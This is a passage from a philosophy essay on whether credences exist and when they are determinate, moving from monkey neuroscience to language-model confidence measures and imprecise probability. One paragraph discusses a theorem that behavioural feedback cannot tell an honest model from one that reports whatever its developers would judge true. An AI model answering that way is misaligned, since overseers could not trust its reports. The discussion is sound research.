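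There is good evidence that these signals affect choices. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* describes an experiment in which researchers injected a neuron-silencing drug where they had recorded value signals. Both monkeys then picked the less valuable target more often when the two values were close. Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues reported in 2020 that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex made monkeys choose as if a particular offer had become more valuable. This suggests that the area does more than help with the comparison, which alone might explain the worse choices after the injections.

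### Are there probabilities in the brain?

Models in which animals weigh possibilities by their probability often fit these experiments well. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, found that one such model explains monkeys' accuracy in the dots task and predicts their confidence, including how the two differ. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* reports a similar result for people, whose bets on the location and pitch of sounds closely tracked the uncertainty in a model of hearing.

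The philosopher Michael Rescorla thinks such successes support realism. He holds that the brain has states that play the role of probabilities, and that the models describe approximately how those states change. Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argued in 2012 that we should instead treat the models as useful tools for predicting behaviour and organising data about it, at least until we know more about the mechanisms. Their disagreement resembles the one between realists and constructivists about credence. A good fit between model and behaviour can't settle it, because even a lookup table could behave as if it were calculating probabilities.

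Rescorla's stronger argument is about what happens when one part of the model changes. People tend to assume that light comes from above when they judge an object's shape from its shading. Training can shift this assumption, and their judgements in a different task then shift too. We would expect this if both tasks used the same inner state, but a summary of behaviour in the first task gives us no reason to expect it. Fetsch and colleagues made a similar prediction. They used only the monkeys' choices of the sure reward to estimate how the current had changed the evidence, and this estimate predicted how the current would change the monkeys' choices of direction.

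This is good evidence for a shared inner signal, but weaker evidence that the signal represents a probability. Kiani and Shadlen suggest that the monkeys may learn by association which combinations of signal and elapsed time lead to a reward. A monkey that learns this way needs only a rule for when to take the sure reward, not a state that represents 0.8. An artificial network can learn something similar. The one in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* learned to use a single variable for both its decisions and its confidence, much as the parietal neurons seem to. We have more reason to call the signal a credence if the animal also uses it for other purposes, such as learning from mistakes and adjusting to new rewards.

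### Keeling and Street on language models

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers who study them often report that a model is, for example, 75% confident in an answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, separate three questions about these reports: whether researchers mean them literally, whether the models have credences, and whether current methods reveal those credences.

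Keeling and Street think researchers generally mean these reports of a model's confidence literally. "75% confident" can't just be shorthand for the probability that a certain token comes next, because researchers attribute confidence about films and geography, not only about tokens. Researchers also want more than useful probabilities, since many say they want honest models and recognise that a model could give well-calibrated answers by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street also reject a constructivist reading, since researchers rarely base these reports on a model's pattern of choices. Even if researchers do mean the reports literally, they could all be mistaken.

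Keeling and Street found the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have credences. A model that can find its way around an environment described in text might have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it might have learned statistical patterns in language that let it predict the right words. These explanations seem compatible. A monkey's neurons also register statistical patterns, and for a functionalist, whether such patterns amount to credences depends on what they do.

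Researchers can train a second, smaller network, called a probe, to predict better than chance from a language model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street point out that this wouldn't distinguish beliefs from desires that happened to correlate with the truth. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered the activity that separated true statements from false ones, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is closer to the evidence we wanted from the monkeys, but it doesn't provide a scale for measuring credence. If a probe assigns 0.7 to a statement, the number might reflect the probe's uncertainty about the model rather than the model's uncertainty about the world.

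The answer may be different for systems that contain more than a language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss language agents, which combine a model with files that record observations, goals and plans. One such agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town, invited the residents and asked what they would like to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent has beliefs and desires according to interpretivists and to dispositionalists who don't require conscious experience. On Schwitzgebel's account, it may be only a borderline case. We could easily change this agent's beliefs by editing the file, but a sentence in a file doesn't have a degree of confidence attached. If we wrote "there is probably alien life", the degree would be part of what the agent believes, as it is on the view that credences are beliefs about probability.

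### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, put the same question to it many times and count the answers, or look at the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. To see how these measures can differ, suppose we ask a model whether there is life beyond Earth. It assigns 0.30 to the token "Yes", 0.18 to "yes", 0.42 to "No" and 0.10 to "Unlikely". Keeling and Street discuss several rules for turning such numbers into a credence, including the first three here:

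| Rule | Credence in alien life |
|---|---|
| Use "Yes" only | 0.30 |
| Add up all the ways of saying yes | 0.48 |
| Divide that sum by the total for yes and no | 0.53 |
| Do the same, but count "Unlikely" as a no | 0.48 |

Only the third rule puts the credence above 0.5, because it ignores an answer that expresses doubt. Keeling and Street know of no good way to combine a probability for "Yes" with a probability for a word like "probably" or "unlikely". Another problem is that a model can assign different probabilities when we ask the same question in different words.

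If we count answers instead, the result depends on our settings. The temperature setting controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to sum to 1. The third rule then gives 0.41 instead of 0.53, because the affirmative probability is split between "Yes" and "yes", and squaring shrinks smaller probabilities proportionally more. Another common setting restricts the model to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds some threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the model always answers "No".

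Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and not restricting which tokens can be sampled, since these settings preserve the probabilities that the model learned. But if each answer is one token, the frequency of each answer over many samples will then approach its output probability. The frequencies come from sampling those probabilities, so agreement between the two measures isn't independent evidence of a credence.

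Asking the model for a number seems more direct, but Keeling and Street object that chance partly determines its answer. We can deal with this by asking many times, and people's reports vary too. A more serious worry is that a model may have learned to give the numbers that people would give or approve of. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about the weather, but can check only its answers about temperature, not those about sunshine. One possible system reports what it believes, while another reports whatever the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are correct throughout training, both systems get the same feedback, so feedback that depends only on behaviour can't guarantee an honest system. The theorem doesn't imply that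 any particular model is dishonest, and it assumes that the system has beliefs to report.

We could also offer the model Mira's choice between a ticket on alien life and a ticket on its absence. If its choices, stated confidence and repeated answers all changed together when we gave it new evidence, a common inner state would naturally explain this. But the model also makes these choices in text, and it might have learned to imitate someone whose words and bets agree. We would need to find the state and alter it to tell the difference.

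### Utilities from a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in text. They then fitted a utility function to how often each model chose each outcome, and found that the fit was better for larger models than for smaller ones. This method infers the size of utility differences from the frequency of choices. If a model picks the bed over the sofa 90% of the time and the sofa over the floor 60% of the time, the method assigns a larger difference in utility between the bed and the sofa than between the sofa and the floor.

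However, the frequencies depend on the temperature. If it is close to zero, the model will choose the same option nearly every time, so we will learn which option it prefers but not by how much. The frequencies also depend on the format. A model that always picks the first option will look indifferent if we average over both orders, although it may not have compared the outcomes at all. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that the preferences of leading models were highly unstable across changes in how the options were presented.

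A constructivist could accept that a model has utilities if its choices are coherent enough across such changes. A realist would also want to know whether something inside the model produces these choices, and whether it still guides the model when the model is acting on a task instead of answering questions about its preferences.

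## When there is no fact about whether a credence exceeds 0.5

Suppose we observe Mira's choices, ask her to compare propositions and even record her brain activity, and still can't say whether her credence in alien life is above 0.5. Perhaps it is 0.6 and we haven't found out. Mira may not know it either, since people have imperfect access to their own opinions. But there may be no fact about whether her credence exceeds 0.5. Her opinion might be imprecise, so that she doesn't consider alien life more likely than its absence, less likely, or equally likely. Or she might feel quite decided, although all the facts about her fit a credence above 0.5 and another below it equally well.

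The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing a credence that someone has failed to introspect or elicit precisely from one that is itself indeterminate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. If Mira has a hidden credence of 0.6, her credence exceeds 0.5, and a better test could reveal this. But if it is indeterminate whether her credence exceeds 0.5, there is no fact for a test to reveal.

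### Sets of probability functions

Many philosophers represent an imprecise credence by a set of probability functions. Suppose the functions in Mira's set assign probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7 to the claim that alien life exists.

Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, compares this model with the supervaluationist account of vagueness. On that account, "Mira is tall" is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable way of making "tall" precise, and indeterminate if it is true on only some of them. Similarly, the claim that Mira's credence in alien life exceeds 0.5 is true if every function in her set assigns alien life more than 0.5, false if none does, and neither true nor false if only some do, as when the functions range from 0.4 to 0.7. Even then, it is true that her credence either exceeds 0.5 or doesn't, because this holds on every function.

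The set of functions contains more information than the range of values for each proposition. Suppose the values range from 0.4 to 0.7 for alien life and from 0.2 to 0.5 for intelligent alien life. Although these ranges overlap, Mira is definitely less confident in intelligent alien life if every function gives it a lower value than alien life.

Mira can have little evidence without having an imprecise credence. She knows nothing about whether the number of stars is even, yet a credence of 0.5 seems right. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a harder example. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, points out a problem with choosing 0.5 whenever no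 other number comes to mind. If you give 0.5 to rain in London at midday on a distant date, you presumably can't also give 0.5 to rain at both 11.50 and midday. Mira would have the same trouble if she gave 0.5 to both alien life and intelligent alien life.

New evidence can settle whether a credence exceeds 0.5 when this was previously indeterminate. On the standard rule, Mira revises each function separately. A telescope reading that is twice as probable if there is alien life as if there is none would move her range from 0.4 to 0.7 up to about 0.57 to 0.82, so her credence would then definitely exceed 0.5.

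### Gaps in preference and confidence

Savage assumed that an agent can rank any two acts. Suppose instead that Mira prefers "bed if alien life, floor if not" to any lottery for the bed with fewer than 40 winning tickets out of 100, and prefers any lottery with more than 70 winning tickets to that gamble. From 40 to 70 tickets, she has no preference. Every probability function that gives alien life a value from 0.4 to 0.7 fits her preferences, so we can represent her by the set of all these functions. If she lacked a preference only from 55 to 70 tickets, her credence would be imprecise but definitely above 0.5.

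Gaps in her comparisons of confidence have the same effect. A complete ordering determines whether she is more confident in alien life than in its absence, even if it leaves her exact credence open. If she can't compare the two, the ordering doesn't determine which she is more confident in.

Someone can have no preference between two things without finding them equally good. The philosopher Mark Kaplan describes indifference as a determination that two options are equally preferable, which someone who is undecided hasn't made. We can tell the two states apart by slightly improving one option. Suppose Mira has no preference between the bed and a hammock. A better pillow would make the bed slightly more attractive to her, but she still wouldn't prefer either one. If the bed and the hammock had the same utility for her, the improved bed would have a higher utility than the hammock, and she would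 prefer it. She doesn't, so their utilities aren't equal.

We can represent her values by a set of utility functions. With the floor at 0 and the bed at 1, the hammock might range from 0.8 to 1.3, while the bed with the better pillow is at 1.1. Every function puts the bed above the floor, so it is true that she values the bed over the floor. It is indeterminate whether she values the bed over the hammock, because the functions rank those two differently. This needn't make her credences indeterminate, because we can test them using bets with the bed and the floor as prizes.

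Some economists and psychologists might object that if Mira has to choose, she must consider whatever she picks at least as good as any other option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that indifference and indecision differ in behaviour, since slightly improving one option breaks a tie but needn't end indecision.

The same test distinguishes a credence of exactly 0.5 from an imprecise one. Suppose we add to the gamble on alien life a treat worth 0.1 that Mira gets whether she wins or loses. If her credence is 0.5, that gamble is now worth 0.6 to her and the reverse gamble 0.5, so she takes the gamble on alien life. If her range is 0.4 to 0.7, then on the function that assigns 0.4 to alien life, the reverse gamble is still better, at 0.6 to 0.5. The treat would have to be worth more than 0.2 for the gamble on alien life to be better on every function.

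However, small improvements don't rule out the possibility that Mira has a definite preference and can't tell what it is. Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, may help rule it out. If someone's credence in black ranges from 0 to 2/3 and she judges each bet by its lowest expected value, she will prefer red (1/3) to black (0), and black or yellow (2/3) to red or yellow (1/3), as people typically do. Katie Steele has pointed out that someone who maximised expected utility with a hidden precise credence wouldn't have both preferences. But Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have suggested that people have both because they treat the bets like real offers from someone who might have rigged the odds.

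### When interpretations tie

Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson argued in 2012 that interpretivism leads to indeterminate credences. They start from a version of the view on which an agent's mental state is the set of probability and utility functions that make the best sense of her behavioural dispositions. Several probability functions may do this equally well. If so, nothing else in her mental state could select one, and her credence is indeterminate.

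For example, credences in alien life of 0.4, 0.57 and anything in between all fit Mira's preferences among gambles if we choose her utilities to match. If these interpretations are equally good, it is indeterminate whether her credence exceeds 0.5. She may still have no gaps in her preferences and always choose the gamble on alien life without hesitation. We have to represent her by a set of credence-utility pairs, because each credence predicts her choices only when combined with the right utilities. A credence of 0.4 does so only if she cares more about comfort when there is alien life.

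The argument seems valid, but its conclusion depends on which facts an interpretation has to fit. Hájek and Smithson mention only behavioural dispositions. Lewis also considered an agent's evidence and which desires are reasonable, and he later added which inner states people have. Each of these could break a tie between interpretations. A realist will say that the tie shows only that we don't yet know Mira's credence, unless her inner states also fail to settle it.

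### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise credences. Here is his argument with slightly different prizes. Someone offers Mira two bets, one straight after the other:

- On the first bet, she loses $10 if there is alien life and wins $12 if there isn't.
- On the second bet, she wins $12 if there is alien life and loses $10 if there isn't.

She cares only about money, values each dollar equally, knows that both offers are coming, and won't change her mind about alien life in between. Accepting both bets earns her $2 for certain, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

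If she has a precise credence p in alien life, the expected values of the bets in dollars are

12(1 − p) − 10p = 12 − 22p and 12p − 10(1 − p) = 22p − 10.

The first bet has positive expected value if her credence p is below about 0.55, and the second if p is above about 0.45. Any precise credence meets at least one of these conditions, so she accepts at least one bet. But suppose her credence ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. At 0.7 the first bet has an expected value of −$3.40, and at 0.4 the second has an expected value of −$1.20. If she may refuse any bet that has negative expected value on some credence function in her set, she may refuse both.

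Elga considers and rejects several other rules. The agent could bet as if her credence were 0.55, the midpoint of her range. But if her evidence is too unspecific to justify an exact credence, it is odd that it should justify paying exactly 55 cents for a $1 ticket. Under a second rule, refusing the first bet narrows her range, so that she then accepts the second. Elga objects that she would be changing her opinion without new evidence, like someone who becomes confident of rain because he has put on a poncho. Under a third rule, she should avoid irrational sequences of choices, or make a plan and keep to it. She could then refuse the second bet on its own but not after refusing the first. But the bet offers the same money in both situations, and she cares only about money.

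Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele argue instead, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that rational choice with imprecise credences is possible. One defence of this view, which Chandler also develops in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, lets Mira think ahead. Suppose she follows maximin, choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If she has accepted the first bet, she will accept the second, because a certain $2 is better than a minimum of −$3.40. If she has refused the first, she will refuse the second, because 0 is better than −$1.20. Knowing this, she treats the first choice as one between $2 and nothing, so she accepts both bets.

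Mahtani objects that people with imprecise credences usually can't predict their own bets in this way, because they decide on a whim. She thinks the suggestions about plans and sequences are more promising, though their defenders have to answer Elga's argument. Elga's own view also faces a problem, because people waver over bets all the time. If rationality requires steady betting, ordinary people are irrational far more often than we thought.

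Even if Elga is right, his conclusion applies only to perfectly rational agents. He allows that a decision rule for imprecise credences might describe imperfectly rational agents. Mira's gaps in preference could be irrational and still be real, just as she could irrationally have a credence of 0.6 that there is alien life and 0.7 that there isn't. An interpretivist might object that if rationality requires precise credences, we should prefer interpretations that assign them. But this wouldn't tell us which precise credence to assign. When an interpretation that assigns 0.4 ties with one that assigns 0.57, each already gives Mira a single probability function, so Elga's argument doesn't remove the indeterminacy.

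### Seven choices out of ten

Suppose we offer Mira an even gamble on ten occasions, with the bed as the prize whichever side she takes, and she takes the alien-life side seven times. Someone with a steady credence of 0.7 who made no mistakes would take that side every time, so Mira's choices don't show that her credence is 0.7. They also aren't strong evidence of any leaning, since a fair coin produces seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time. Titelbaum notes in *Precise Credences* that inconstant betting was a problem for de Finetti's definition of credence because it made assigning someone a particular number difficult.

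Mira might have a steady credence of 0.6 and sometimes choose badly because she is tired or inattentive. Her credence might shift, so that it is 0.6 on seven occasions and 0.4 on three. Or she might have no determinate credence and choose on a whim. It is true throughout that her credence exceeds 0.5 if it is steady at 0.6, true only on some occasions if it shifts, and never determinately true if she chooses on a whim. We need to know more about her to decide between these explanations:

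| If we ... | Steady credence, noisy choices | Shifting credence | No determinate credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give her more time and a better prize | She takes the alien-life side more consistently | She still changes sides when her opinion changes | She still changes sides |
| Cancel the gamble and offer it again five minutes later | She usually returns to the alien-life side | She repeats her choice unless something has changed her mind | She may switch for no reason |
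| Observe her surprise and what she calls "probable" | They favour alien life even when her choice doesn't | They change with her choices | They don't consistently favour either side |

Mahtani suggests varying the price of a ticket that pays $1 if there is alien life. Someone with a precise credence wavers at only one price, rather than over a range of prices as someone with an imprecise credence does. Noise can also make a precise credence look imprecise by causing wavering over a range, but this range should shrink when the person takes more care. Some apparent noise may be a shift in confidence, as it seems to have been in the monkeys that watched moving dots.

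The same explanations apply if Mira takes the bed on some nights and the hammock on others. She might have a steady preference for the bed but choose carelessly, or prefer the hammock only when it is hot, or have no preference. If her choices change with the weather, we have good reason to think that her preference does too.

One could also build the variation into an account of what credences are. In *The Dispositional Account of Credence*, Mahtani represents an agent by how she would choose in a range of nearby possible situations where she has her actual evidence, preferences and powers of reasoning. A claim about her credence is true if, in each situation, her choices fit some credence function that makes the claim true. Suppose we make Mira name a fair price for the ticket, and she says 60 cents in some situations and 45 in others. Then it is true that her credence is above 0.4, but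 it isn't true that it is above 0.5, or that it is at most 0.5. We need the prices to get this result, because if she only chose sides in an even gamble, all her choices would fit a credence of exactly 0.5.

This account also avoids a strange consequence of representing Mira by a set of functions. Suppose her credence in alien life ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. An astronomer who knows whether there is alien life covers both faces of a fair coin, writes the true answer on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and tosses it. It lands with "alien life" showing. Mira now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if there is alien life, so each function in the set must give heads and alien life the same value. Her credence in heads therefore spreads from 0.5 to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, although she seems to have learned nothing about how the coin landed. Philosophers call this dilation.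 On Mahtani's account, Mira can go on betting on heads at even odds and wavering about alien life, provided her bets on the two agree when someone offers them together.

But the account relies on setting aside situations in which Mira reasons badly. To tell a lapse in reasoning from a whim, we still need facts about her beyond her choices. Mahtani doesn't intend the account to reduce credences to choices, and expects a fuller version to fit with functionalism.

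### In-between cases

Mira's dispositions can also conflict without any wavering. Schwitzgebel thinks that in many cases it is neither quite right to say that someone believes something nor quite right to deny it. These cases arise from self-deception, gradual learning, forgetting, and ignorance of related facts. He gives the example of Joe, who knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but thinks Budweiser isn't a type of beer, so it isn't quite right to say either that he believes there is beer in his fridge or that he doesn't.

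Suppose Mira is confident that there are microbes on other planets but thinks that microbes aren't alive. She would bet heavily on microbes and against "alien life". She expects the microbes to reproduce and evolve, yet she would say that we are probably alone. These dispositions may all be stable, so a range from 0.4 to 0.7 would misdescribe her credence that there is alien life. We might say that she is confident in one proposition and doubts another, but the two propositions are hard to separate if microbes are in fact alive.

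Schwitzgebel holds that whether it is appropriate to ascribe a belief depends partly on the context and on the ascriber's judgement. A colleague who wants help looking for traces of bacteria might count Mira as confident in alien life, while a pollster might count her as doubtful. On this view, no further fact about Mira would show which of them is right.

A deviation from the usual pattern matters more if it leads us to expect others. If Mira refuses to bet on alien life because she hates gambling, we have no reason to expect her to doubt it in other circumstances. If she bets against it because she thinks microbes aren't alive, we should expect many other deviations.

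### Do exact edges move the problem?

A common reason for representing credences with sets is that nothing seems to make Mira's credence 0.424 rather than 0.425. But if her range is from 0.4 to 0.7, we can ask what makes its lower end 0.4 rather than 0.401. Her preferences among lotteries are unlikely to determine this. She may firmly prefer a lottery with 80 winning tickets to the gamble on alien life, hesitate at 72, and be unable to choose at 65, without there being an exact number at which her preference ends.

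Elga mentions the suggestion that the range itself might have vague boundaries. We could represent this by a set of sets, with some putting the lower end at 0.39 and others at 0.41, but it would be just as hard to explain the limits on which sets to include. It seems better to treat the exact ends as features of the model rather than facts about the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Peter Walley thought that most models of this kind capture an agent's dispositions only partially.

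Even an exact measurement of Mira's brain might not settle whether her credence exceeds 0.5. A neuron can have an exact firing rate even if the role that rate plays in her reasoning and choices fits a credence of 0.48 as well as one of 0.52.

So a set with exact edges moves the problem to the edges, but this often doesn't matter for whether a credence exceeds 0.5. If Mira's range runs from about 0.4 to about 0.7, it includes values on both sides of 0.5 wherever exactly it ends. If it runs from about 0.6 to about 0.8, her credence is above 0.5. The exact edges matter when one of them is close to 0.5. If nothing settles whether her range begins at 0.49 or 0.51, then nothing settles whether it is determinately true that her credence exceeds 0.5.
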